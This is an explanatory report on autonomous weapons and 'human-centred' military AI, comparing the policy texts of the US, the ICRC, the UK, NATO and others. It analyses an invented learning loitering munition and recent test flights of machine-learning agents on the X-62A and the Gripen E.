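# Human-centred military AI and the delegation of weapons to machine-learning systems

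## Basic terms for weapons, autonomy and machine learning

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, from sorting surveillance footage to steering drones and picking targets. Since 2018 armed forces and humanitarian bodies have promised that this software will be "human-centred", though the label has several meanings. Critics fear that armed forces will nonetheless let algorithms control whole weapons, including the choice of what to attack, and that these algorithms will learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by engineers. States have discussed weapons that attack without human approval since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 the parties gave their expert group two more years of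 work, as the Turkish outlet Anews reported, and left open whether the result will be binding.

Part of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about terminology, so this report defines its terms first. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a Just Security commentary on United States policy, says that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate related terms.

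### The stages of an attack and the law that governs it

Soldiers call the steps of an attack, from finding an object to assessing the result of the strike, the "kill chain". Suppose people with ordinary equipment attack a vehicle that carries an air-defence radar. A surveillance drone films a track through a wood, and an analyst notices something large under the trees. To identify it, the analyst checks its outline and antenna against reference pictures and tries to rule out alternatives such as a civilian crane lorry. A commander decides whether to attack this object now with this weapon, and a pilot strikes. Somebody then assesses whether the strike destroyed the vehicle, whether it hurt anyone else, and whether to strike again. Soldiers divide the kill chain up in different ways, and Just Security uses the phrase for the shorter sequence of identifying, tracking and engaging a target.

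Most of the controversy is about two steps in this sequence, selecting a target and attacking it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, calls these the "critical functions" in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019). In the example, the commander selects the target by choosing this vehicle, and the pilot attacks it by carrying out the strike. A machine can take over the search or the flying while people still perform both critical functions.

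It is less clear where identification fits among the critical functions. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegates to the CCW talks discussed new ICRC wording on these functions in September 2025, and the draft in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) lists "identify" beside "select" and "engage". The question matters because, if a weapon strikes everything its software labels a radar vehicle, labelling an object also selects it as a target.

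International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs a commander's decision to attack. The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions requires them to take all feasible care to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

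How hard these rules are to apply depends largely on the target. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) distinguishes "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, from objects that become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time of the strike. A military radar's status does not change in this way, so distinction for a radar vehicle is largely a matter of identifying it correctly. Proportionality does not become easier to assess in the same way, because it depends on who and what is near the vehicle.

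### Autonomous weapons, AI weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the 2023 US directive similarly covers weapons that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

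An autonomous weapon operates "without further human intervention" only after a person has activated it. The ICRC explains that the weapon's sensors then pick up signals such as heat, shape or speed, and software matches them against a "target profile", a generalised description of what the weapon should attack, such as the infrared signature of a military vehicle. People choose this profile in advance, but the weapon still counts as autonomous, as the December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS expressly states. The user does not know which specific object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

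Autonomous weapons do not require AI. Warships carry anti-missile systems that detect and engage incoming missiles by themselves, and air-defence systems with autonomous modes generally run on simple hand-written rules rather than machine learning. An invented example is a rule that the system fires if an object is heading towards the ship at more than 300 metres per second and sends no friendly identification signal. An engineer wrote every condition, and other engineers can read them.

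In machine learning, developers train software on data or through trial and error instead of writing out its rules. A weapon can use machine learning without being autonomous. For example, a drone may use a learned program only to hold its course when jamming cuts off satellite navigation, while a pilot picks the target and releases the weapon. It is autonomous if machine-learning software for automatic target recognition controls its critical functions. The ICRC wrote in 2019 that such software could form the basis of future autonomous weapons and would make them less predictable.

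The same recognition software can also be part of a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human who decides. Besides identifying targets, such a system can, in the ICRC's examples, gather open-source information about where civilians are and recommend the weapon that would harm the fewest of them. Identical code could be used in a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on where its output goes. A system that shows its output to a commander as advice supports a decision, but the ICRC treats a system whose output directly starts an attack as in effect an autonomous weapon.

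There is disagreement about whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by how a force uses it. The CCW's expert group adopted a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to a Greek press report, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), it covers one or more weapons that can together locate, select and strike a target without human intervention. Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, stated for the record that the whole characterisation is based on capability. In another automatic United Nations transcript, he adds that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to use a system's design purpose or primary function instead.

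Just Security interprets the Pentagon's categories differently, treating a weapon as fully autonomous only if it is both able and authorised to select and engage targets without a human. Its example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. Under this reading of the Pentagon's approach, a force that follows that practice is using a semi-autonomous weapon. Under the chair's approach, the drone's capability alone would seem to bring it within the definition.

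### Human in, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the human's role rather than the machine's abilities. With a human *in* the loop, a human must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a human watches and can stop it. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody can approve or stop the weapon's attacks once it is active.

The Pentagon's terms match these only roughly. Its "semi-autonomous" weapons correspond to a human in the loop, because they may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, so the operator need not pick every tank. Just Security gives an example in which the distinction becomes unclear. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered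 by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt single tanks across the area, it is uncertain whether they are still carrying out the operator's selection or making their own. In den Bosch drew a similar line. He counted a formation that the attacking personnel have themselves determined as a specific group of targets, but not a class of objects within which the weapon determines which ones to engage. A weapon that works through such a class stays within the CCW characterisation.

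"Operator-supervised" weapons are those with a human on the loop. The American definition counts them as autonomous weapons even though a human supervises them. The usual reason for having them is speed. If twenty missiles arrive within a minute and someone must approve each interception, some missiles will get through. The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense directive, replaced in 2023, allowed human-supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and vessels against time-critical or saturation attacks, but barred them from selecting humans as targets.

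Supervision also needs a working radio link and enough time for the human to react. A weapon can begin its flight with a human on the loop and finish it with the human out of the loop if an enemy jams the signal, even though the weapon itself has not changed.

### How a recogniser learns from labelled images

The part of a weapon that matches sensor data to a target profile can be a hand-written rule or a learned recogniser. Developers build a learned recogniser roughly as follows (all figures are illustrative).

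Developers collect images, say 50,000 aerial photographs of vehicles. People label each photograph 1 if it shows an air-defence radar vehicle and 0 if it shows anything else. The recogniser is typically a neural network, which can be treated here as a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The formula takes in the brightness and colour values of an image and produces a score between 0 and 1. At the start the parameters are random, so the scores are useless.

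Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors. For each image, a training program compares the score *s* with the label and computes a penalty. A common choice is −ln(*s*) when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − *s*) when the label is 0. For an image of a radar vehicle, labelled 1, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.30, so confident mistakes receive a much larger penalty than mild doubts. The program uses calculus to find which direction of change in each parameter would lower the penalty. It shifts all the parameters slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with the next batch of images, many thousands of times.

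Nobody writes a rule about antennas. Training can fit the parameters to any feature that separates the 1s from the 0s in these photographs, including unintended ones, such as the kind of road the radar vehicles were standing on. An engineer can read the anti-missile rule above and say what it will do, but cannot do the same with millions of fitted numbers.

Developers keep some labelled images out of training and use them as a test set. They or the armed force also choose a threshold, and the system classes an object as a radar vehicle if the object's score reaches it. Suppose the test set contains 200 radar vehicles and 800 other vehicles.

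| Threshold | Radar vehicles above it (of 200) | Other vehicles above it (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 180 | 8 |
| 0.98 | 140 | 1 |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.98 prevents strikes on seven vehicles misclassified as radars but causes the weapon to miss forty more radars. No threshold avoids both errors unless the scores separate radars from vehicles perfectly. Somebody has to decide how many missed radars to accept to avoid one wrong strike, and with an autonomous weapon that person decides before launch, for every object the weapon will encounter.

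A score of 0.95 can be read as "95 out of 100 such objects are radar vehicles" only if someone has checked that the scores behave that way on images like those the weapon will encounter. The score also concerns only the one question in the labels, so this recogniser has no output for a family beside the vehicle.

### The running example

An invented loitering munition will serve as a test case for the concepts that follow. A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and destroys itself. An officer assigns this one a search area of 100 square kilometres, about the size of Paris within its city limits, and a search time of 40 minutes. It strikes whatever its learned recogniser classes as an air-defence radar vehicle, without anyone approving the strike. The recogniser's parameters stay fixed during the flight.

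People make their decisions earlier here than in the attack in the wood. They choose the area, time, class of target and threshold, then launch the munition. Its software finds, identifies and selects a target, and the munition strikes it. No commander considers the particular vehicle and its surroundings at the time of the strike. The strike destroys the munition, so someone has to assess the damage afterwards. The munition is an autonomous weapon by every definition above because the officer chose a class of target, not a particular vehicle or formation.

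This example is a fairly favourable test for the weapon, because the target is an object rather than a person and is military by nature, the category to which the ICRC would limit such weapons. It is also realistic. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition and which can reportedly use AI to select and engage targets without an operator, according to Just Security. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that detects and destroys radar emitters, dates from the early 1990s. Because the Harpy homes on radar emissions, it cannot find a radar that its crew has switched off, but it also won't mistake a civilian lorry for a radar, since the lorry gives off no such emissions. A camera with a learned recogniser can find the switched-off radar, but it can also mistake the lorry for one, with a score of 0.93.

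## What "human-centred" means in military AI policy

An army that launches this loitering munition could still call its use of AI "human-centred". Whether that would be true depends on what the army means, because governments and humanitarian bodies use the label, and phrases close to it, for four different commitments:

- AI benefits people. An army uses it to make somebody better off, for instance by keeping its own pilots out of danger or by killing fewer civilians.
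- AI assists people. It helps soldiers and officials do their work and does not replace them.
- AI respects everyone it affects. In practice, the people who build and use it take account of its effects on all those people, enemy soldiers included.
- AI stays under human control. People make the decisions that matter most, above all about what to attack, or can at least change them in time.

An army can keep one of these promises, such as human control or benefit to people, while breaking another. An automatic missile defence on a warship can save sailors' lives without anyone approving its shots. An officer who personally orders an unlawful bombing has full control over the attack, but it does not benefit the people being bombed.

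### The American strategy: benefit and assistance

The US Department of Defense adopted an AI strategy in the summer of 2018 and published an unclassified summary of it on 12 February 2019. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, reported that the Pentagon seemed to be responding both to critics who thought it careless about the risks of AI in weapons and to critics who thought it too slow to match rival nations. In June 2018, Google had announced that it would leave Project Maven, a programme to speed up the analysis of drone video and help soldiers identify potential targets. Thousands of Google employees had signed a petition against the work.

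Early in its *Summary of the 2018 Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the US Department of Defense promises to use AI "in a human-centered manner". It gives four aims for this: to support and protect American servicemembers and civilians around the world, to protect the country and its citizens, to create an efficient organisation, and to become a pioneer in spreading AI through a global enterprise. All four are benefits, though the last two go mainly to the Department. Foreign civilians may benefit too, because the Department predicts that more accurate assessments and more precise missions will reduce civilian casualties. This prediction leaves open who or what decides on a strike.

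The second meaning also appears in the preface, where the Department promises tools that "empower, not replace, those who serve". The Department gives priority to systems that take over tedious mental or physical work, and it hopes people will then have more attention for "higher-level reasoning and judgment".

Human judgement over force comes up nine pages after the label, in a passage on ethics and safety that cites the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons as one example of existing guidance. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It predates the strategy by six years, and removing "in a human-centered manner" from the summary would not have changed the Department's requirements for weapons.

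The Department did not define the phrase, but its advisers came close to doing so. The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside technology experts, spent a year on proposals for ethical principles and published them in October 2019. In the supporting document to its *AI Principles*, the board reasons that ethics and law are standards for judging human deliberation, decisions and actions, so a commitment to ethics is a commitment to people. AI should therefore be human-centred, meaning that it should "augment human performance, enhance human judgment, and extend moral agency".

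The Defense Innovation Board uses "human-centred" mainly to mean that AI assists people, and partly to mean that people control it, but it applies the term unevenly. For the use of force, the board insists on human deliberation and cites the Pentagon's policy that autonomous weapons must not replace appropriate human judgement. For personnel decisions, logistics and predicting mechanical failures, it accepts that a system may replace human judgement in parts of a task as well as assist it. So even the board, which explained the term more fully than the Department of Defense had, did not rule out replacing people with AI.

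### The Red Cross paper: control

In June 2019, four months after the American summary came out, the ICRC published its own "human-centred approach". The Pentagon had started with what AI could do for people, while the ICRC starts with people's legal obligations. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions are addressed to people, and courts hold people to account for breaking them. Combatants must therefore make the judgements these rules require, and in the ICRC's view they cannot pass that duty to "a machine, a piece of software or an algorithm".

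The ICRC therefore calls for human control over tasks, and human judgement in decisions, wherever the consequences for people's lives may be serious. It is most concerned with decisions on the use of force, but it also includes decision-support software and decisions such as whom to detain and for how long.

The ICRC also uses the language of assistance, and its wording is easy to confuse with the Pentagon's. It wants AI to "augment human decision-makers, not replace them", whereas the Pentagon had promised not to replace "those who serve". Suppose an air force buys drones that select their own targets and gives every displaced pilot a new job planning drone missions. This would meet the Pentagon's commitment but not the ICRC's, because the drones would replace the human decision-maker in each attack.

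The ICRC also thinks that forces may have to design and use AI so that it informs decisions at "human speed", without accelerating them to "machine speed" and beyond human intervention. Suppose targeting software proposes a target every ten seconds and a proper check takes ten minutes. One commander can then check only one proposal in sixty. The force can hire sixty commanders, slow the software down, or let most proposals through unchecked. Slowing the software down preserves judgement but gives up much of the speed the force probably bought it for. The American summary, by contrast, lists speed of operations among the things AI will improve.

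The ICRC acknowledges an "inherent tension" between the pursuit of AI and the central place of the human being in armed conflict, because developers build these systems to do what people would otherwise do. It says only that this tension will need continued attention, and doesn't claim to have resolved it. The ICRC doesn't oppose new military technology as such, since it accepts that more precise weapons may help to spare civilians, but it maintains that people still need to exercise judgement.

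### The British principles: respect for everyone affected

"Human-Centricity" is the first of five ethical principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which the UK Ministry of Defence wrote after consulting over 100 experts for more than 18 months. The principle requires the Ministry's staff to assess an AI system's good and bad effects on people, from its first design to its retirement. Staff also owe respect to the Ministry's own personnel, to civilians and even to "targets of military action".

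No other document compared here extends the label so explicitly to the enemy. The principle's requirements are fairly mild. Staff must consider a system's effects and make them as positive as possible, giving priority to human life and wellbeing "while taking account of military necessity". The UK Ministry of Defence adds that using a system may be unethical if its harms outweigh its benefits, and that there may be a strong ethical case for a system that leads to a better outcome.

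*Human Centricity for AI UK Defence*, a training card produced with the Ministry's science laboratory Dstl, turns the principle into a procedure for developers, which it describes as in effect a cost-benefit analysis. Developers list everyone the system affects, including adversaries, and consider seven kinds of effect, ranging from physical safety to food and climate. They then ask whether the system enhances human life and wellbeing, whether its consequences outweigh its ethical costs, what motive lies behind it, and whether a better alternative exists. The card accepts that developers will have to weigh military necessity against ethical concerns. A developer can therefore count the death of an enemy radar crew as a harm and still conclude that the weapon is worth building. The card is an aid to discussion and does not replace a formal ethical risk assessment.

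The Ministry's second principle, "Responsibility", covers human control. It calls for "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised", lets the level of control vary with the system and its context, and treats the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes as essential. A further Ministry policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The panel of ethicists, engineers and officials that advised on the five principles was not involved in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

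### Principles without the label, and the formulas of China and Japan

Some of the most influential texts on military AI do not use the term "human-centred" in their main principles. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles, recommended by the Defense Innovation Board, that require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. None of the five, as printed in the US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), contains the word "human".

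The Board's draft did contain it, and the changes are easy to trace:

| Principle | What the Defense Innovation Board proposed in 2019 | What the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" exercise appropriate judgement and remain responsible for development, deployment, use and outcomes | "DOD personnel" exercise appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for development, deployment and use |
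| Equitable | Steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm persons | Steps to minimise unintended bias |
| Governable | Provision for "human or automated" shutdown of systems that show unintended behaviour | The ability to disengage or deactivate such systems, without a word on who or what does it |

The differences between the Board's wording and the text the Department adopted are easy to overstate. The Department's personnel are human beings, and "will" in the adopted text is firmer than the Board's "should". The removal of "outcomes" is more interesting, because a person can take responsibility for using a system properly and still deny responsibility for what it then did. Neither version requires anyone to approve an attack.

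The Board's comments on the equitable principle also show that the American approach is far from the British idea of respect for targets. The Board avoided the word "fair" because the Department does not want its fights to be fair. It expected the principle to matter more outside combat, since in combat the Department already intends to harm its adversaries where law and ethics allow.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy endorsed six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principle on responsibility, whose text the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reproduces, repeats the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and adds a demand for clear human responsibility. The principle on governability calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to take steps such as switching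 off a system that misbehaves. This language refers to human control, but "appropriate" leaves the amount open. The principles apply to all types of AI, and NATO's plan for autonomous systems confirms that this includes autonomous systems that run on AI. NATO's revised strategy of 2024 lists the same six principles.

Unlike the United States, France explicitly names human control. According to the ICRC, the French defence ministry committed in April 2019 to three principles for military AI: compliance with international law, sufficient human control, and permanent command responsibility.

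China's preferred label, "people-centred", is as open to different readings as the English "human-centred". The Beijing AI Principles of May 2019, which the ICRC quotes, are more specific. They combine control with assistance, calling for more reliable and controllable AI and for cooperation between people and AI that gives "full play to human advantages and characteristics". But the principles are weak evidence of what the Chinese armed forces have promised, because a group of research institutes and technology companies adopted them for AI in general.

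Japan, too, has committed to a civilian text, the AI principles that all members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted in May 2019. Under one of these, on "human-centred values and fairness", users of AI should put in place safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", as appropriate to the context. Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom were also among the 61 countries that endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI at a summit in Seoul in September 2024. Under the blueprint, military AI should be ethical and human-centric and, as a separate item, should have appropriate human involvement. The second item would add little if "human-centric" already meant human control.

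The table below gives the main meaning of each text and the place where control comes in.

| Text | Label or nearest phrase | Main meaning | Where control appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, strategy summary, 2019 | "in a human-centered manner" | Benefit, then assistance | Separately, through the 2012 weapons directive |
| ICRC, June 2019 | "human-centred approach" | Control, with assistance to decision-makers | In the label itself |
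| Defense Innovation Board, October 2019 | "human-centered way" | Assistance | Mainly under "Responsible" |
| US Department of Defense, principles, 2020 | No label | Responsible use | "Responsible" and "Governable" |
| NATO, principles, 2021 | "appropriate human-machine interaction" | Responsible use | "Governability" |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | "Human-Centricity" | Respect for everyone affected | Under "Responsibility", and in a weapons policy |
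| Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | "Human-AI coordination" | Assistance | A call for controllable AI |
| OECD principles, 2019, adopted by Japan among others | "human-centred values" | Respect | A safeguard that depends on context |

### The four meanings applied to the loitering munition

In a hypothetical case, an army has promised human-centred AI, and its lawyers must decide whether the loitering munition fits the promise. The officer has set the threshold at 0.90, and nobody will look at the vehicle before the munition dives.

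If the promise is about benefit, the army can easily make its case. No pilot has to fly towards an air-defence system, and a small warhead may hurt fewer bystanders than a bomb. The test results could also help. If human crews would have got 16 of the test set's 800 other vehicles wrong in the same conditions, against the recogniser's 8, then on that measure the munition halves wrongful strikes. If the crews would have got only 4 wrong, the case weakens, but only because the recogniser is less accurate than people. A better recogniser would meet that objection, even though nobody would be approving the strikes.

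A promise that AI will assist people is harder to apply, because it depends on what the machine must not replace. The munition gives the officer a new tool and need not eliminate anyone's job, so it can meet the Pentagon's test of empowering those who serve. But it replaces the commander who, in the attack in the wood, considered one particular vehicle and its surroundings. Anyone who objects to that is objecting to the loss of a human decision, and is now using "human-centred" to mean human control rather than assistance.

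To respect everyone affected, the army would have to do more work before launch. Under the British principle, somebody would have to think about the radar crew, the lorry drivers on nearby roads and any family living beside the track. The law of war already defines some of what respect for enemies means, such as not attacking people who have surrendered. The recogniser has no output for a surrendering crew or a family, so a careful assessor would ask how likely either is to be in the search area. The answers might lead the army to shrink the area, raise the threshold or decide not to launch the munition. But once the assessor has found the balance favourable, the principle does not require anyone to look at the vehicle that the munition finds.

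Some people hold a stricter view of respect, under which a machine should never decide whether a person dies. That view could rule out the munition, since the radar vehicle probably has people in it. But it does so by requiring a human to make the decision, so here too the objection depends on the control meaning of "human-centred".

Only the promise of control, then, could rule out this weapon however well it performs, and whether it does depends on how much control the army has promised. The munition is ruled out if a person must judge the particular target at the time of the strike, but it may be allowed if the officer's choices before launch count as control. The UK Ministry of Defence expressly allows for control through "the setting of a system's operational parameters". The munition also attacks only targets that are military by nature, as the ICRC's limit requires.

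The Pentagon's 2020 principle that AI must be governable would also require the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to shut down a system that shows unintended behaviour. This may be less useful than it seems. If the munition gives a civilian lorry a score of 0.93, which is above the threshold, the software responds as its designers intended. A person or another sensor would have to notice that the vehicle is a civilian lorry.

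### Whether the label is vague or contradictory

An army can truthfully call this munition human-centred in at least two senses without saying whether a human will decide on the strike. This lends some support to critics who find such language too vague. The Center for Public Integrity complained in 2019 that the Pentagon had not precisely defined when AI was safe enough to use, and had merely repeated a "vague" policy on human judgement. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology and war, worried that the Board's abstract principles would serve as a "veneer of ethical propriety" rather than firm limits on a fast-moving technology.

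Suchman's worry also appears in *Humanity-Centric AI for Armed Conflict*, a 2020 essay by the political theorist Elke Schwarz that makes a more radical complaint. Schwarz asks whether the phrase in her title is a contradiction in terms. She argues that AI works by sorting life into classes and turning it into data that a computer can process, while moral thought about killing is slow, often reaches no clean solution, and requires somebody to weigh the decision and "feel the weight" of it. In her view, people who use AI to solve morally difficult tasks, including identifying potential targets, give up something that only human beings can do.

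Schwarz argues that keeping a human in charge does not solve this problem, because people tend to favour the computer's answer, often cannot follow how a neural network reached it, and work inside a system that rewards speed. She still thinks armed conflict needs a human-centred approach to technology, but she doubts that people can achieve one by treating AI as a mere tool.

The main question is whether identifying a target is itself a moral decision. Often it seems not to be. Whether the object under the trees is a radar vehicle or a crane lorry is a question of fact, and a commander who gets the answer from software can still refuse to attack because of the houses nearby. Schwarz would reply that the commander may no longer be in a fit state to refuse, but that is a claim about how people behave and needs its own evidence. Her argument is much stronger for the loitering munition, which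 identifies and strikes a target in one automatic process, so no one can weigh whether to attack after the target is identified.

Her argument also gives little reason to object to most military uses of AI, and she grants that AI can make supply chains and fighter-jet maintenance leaner and faster. Defenders of broad principles start from these other uses. The American summary describes work on software that predicts when parts will fail on the F-16 and F-35 fighters and the Bradley armoured vehicle. A principle about benefiting and assisting people applies to such software, but a rule that a human must approve each attack does not. The Defense Innovation Board expected most autonomous systems that use AI to have nothing to do with lethal force.

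The Board's example of harm is an administrative one. In 2016 a judge in Idaho ruled that an automated formula for allocating disability benefits was arbitrary and violated due process. The formula rested on flawed data and gave disproportionate results for different groups. The Board feared that the armed forces could make the same mistake if they used old personnel records to choose whom to promote. Concern for the people affected would constrain this use of AI, even though it involves no attack.

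Defenders can also distinguish flexibility from vagueness. The Board wanted its principles to be general enough to adapt, with more detailed guidelines to follow from them. It quoted a statement from the 2016 CCW talks in which the American delegation defended the word "appropriate" by arguing that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon. The right level would depend on factors such as what the weapon does, how its operator interacts with it, how close civilians are and how quickly conditions may change.

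A department that runs hospitals, warehouses and fighter squadrons needs principles that fit all of them. The breadth of the label "human-centred" therefore does not make it empty, but the label does not specify what a weapon is forbidden to do. The detailed guidelines have to settle that, and in the American and British cases the relevant rules are those on human judgement and human involvement in weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence connects these rules to its ethical principles by saying that weapons without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement could not satisfy the values in those principles. The principle that most plainly supports this conclusion is "Responsibility", which mentions human control, while "Human-Centricity" does not mention it.

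## What it means to hand a weapon system to a learning algorithm

Whether a weapon meets a rule on human involvement depends on what its software does. The ICRC distinguishes AI that controls "the whole system" from AI that controls specific functions, such as flight, navigation, surveillance or targeting. But software can control most of a machine without controlling its use of force. A learned program could fly a fighter jet from take-off to landing while the pilot alone decides what to shoot at. In a loitering munition that flies on a hand-written autopilot, a learned recogniser could perform the critical function of choosing which vehicle to destroy.

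To delegate is to give a machine a function to perform within set limits, without human approval of each act. Four questions describe any such arrangement:

1. Which functions does the software perform?
2. Over what area, for how long and against what types of target does it perform them?
3. Can a human revoke the delegation once the weapon is active?
4. Does the software keep learning after deployment?

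The ICRC has urged states to agree limits on autonomous weapons, covering points such as supervision, the ability to deactivate a weapon, its tasks and targets, and how far and how long it operates by itself. Whether a weapon learns also matters because retraining changes its software, so earlier test results may no longer reflect its behaviour.

### Learned flying on the X-62A

In September 2023, software trained by machine learning flew a fighter jet in mock dogfights against a human pilot. The jet was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, ran the programme, which made 21 test flights beginning in December 2022, according to Defense One (2024).

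The developers used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the software, which they call an "agent". In a simulator, the agent's neural network takes in data such as the positions and speeds of both aircraft and outputs flight commands. The simulator scores the results. To use invented values, it might add 1 point for each second the opponent is in the gunsight and subtract 100 for hitting the ground. A training program adjusts the network's parameters to make the actions that led to high totals more likely, then runs more fights. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, spoke of "billions" of simulations.

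An agent trained this way learns to avoid only what lowers its score. Hefron said that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so the team added one before the real flights. Pilots also found that the agents closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, the American company that built some of the agents, recounts that the pilots suggested a rule of thumb linking closing speed to distance, and that engineers put it into the training.

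Other limits stayed outside the agent. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors over 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the agent, steadies the jet and gives control to a safety pilot. The school could therefore rate every flight as low risk even though its chief test pilot called the agents "completely unproven robots". The safety pilots could also disconnect the agent themselves, but they never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

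Engineers have also designed limits that correct an agent without disconnecting it. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a safety filter adjusts a learned controller's commands in a simulation of the X-62A. In a simplified version, the filter could limit the jet's descent each second to a tenth of its height above 10,000 feet, the floor set for Shield AI's agents. The agent could then descend at 500 feet per second at 15,000 feet, but at only 50 feet per second at 10,500 feet. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a filter of this family passed all 14 of its test points on the real aircraft in September 2024, though with a human pilot giving the commands. Such a filter can keep a jet from hitting the ground or entering forbidden airspace, but it cannot determine whether the aircraft ahead is a lawful target.

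The X-62A's agents did not have to determine that either, because the test team supplied a single opponent, a crewed F-16. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries. The flights are therefore good evidence that learned software can fly a fighter in close combat, but not that it can find or identify an enemy. Hefron said the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but he declined to give the results of the real dogfights, which are classified.

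The agents changed between flights. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, its team could update them from flight data and fly the new versions within hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that engineers sometimes even loaded a new version after take-off. But engineers installed these updates, which is different from an agent rewriting its own parameters during a fight.

### Centaur on the Gripen E and on aircraft without pilots

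A Swedish test in 2025 brought machine-learning software closer to the use of weapons. Between 28 May and 3 June, the aircraft maker Saab flew a Gripen E fighter three times with Centaur, an agent built by the German defence company Helsing. The scenario was combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fire missiles at aircraft too far away to see. Centaur had learned by fighting copies of itself in simulation, and Helsing estimates that it gained the equivalent of 50 years of piloting experience in a few hours.

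*Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) lists Centaur's inputs as the mission plan, the rules of engagement, sensor data and tasks from commanders. Its outputs cover manoeuvring, engaging targets and cooperating with other aircraft. People write the mission plan and the rules of engagement, but a rule that enters a neural network as data is weaker than a safety trip because, unless separate code enforces the rule, the agent follows it only as well as it has learned to in training.

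A human kept control of firing on these flights. According to Helsing (2025), the pilot switched Centaur on, a safety pilot could take back control at any time, and the agent gave "fire commands to the pilot". The organisers had also arranged the opponent, which on the third flight was a crewed Gripen D. Centaur worked out how to manoeuvre against this aircraft and when to fire, but it did not have to distinguish an enemy from other traffic, such as airliners.

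Accounts differ on how much of the flying Centaur did. Helsing writes of "full machine control", whereas Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) reports that the first two flights ran through a simulator and that on the third a pilot followed the agent's commands. Saab's press release, reprinted in Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), mentions a real opponent only for the third flight, so the simulator may only have supplied the opponent for the first two. Even if it did, it would remain unclear whether Centaur or the pilot moved the controls.

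Helsing's claim that Centaur has "human-level capabilities" is also hard to check. Saab varied the starting distances and speeds and cut off data from commanders, but neither company's announcement gives scores. Saab is also not a neutral judge, because it owns 5 percent of Helsing, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*. The companies planned to keep training the agent after the flights.

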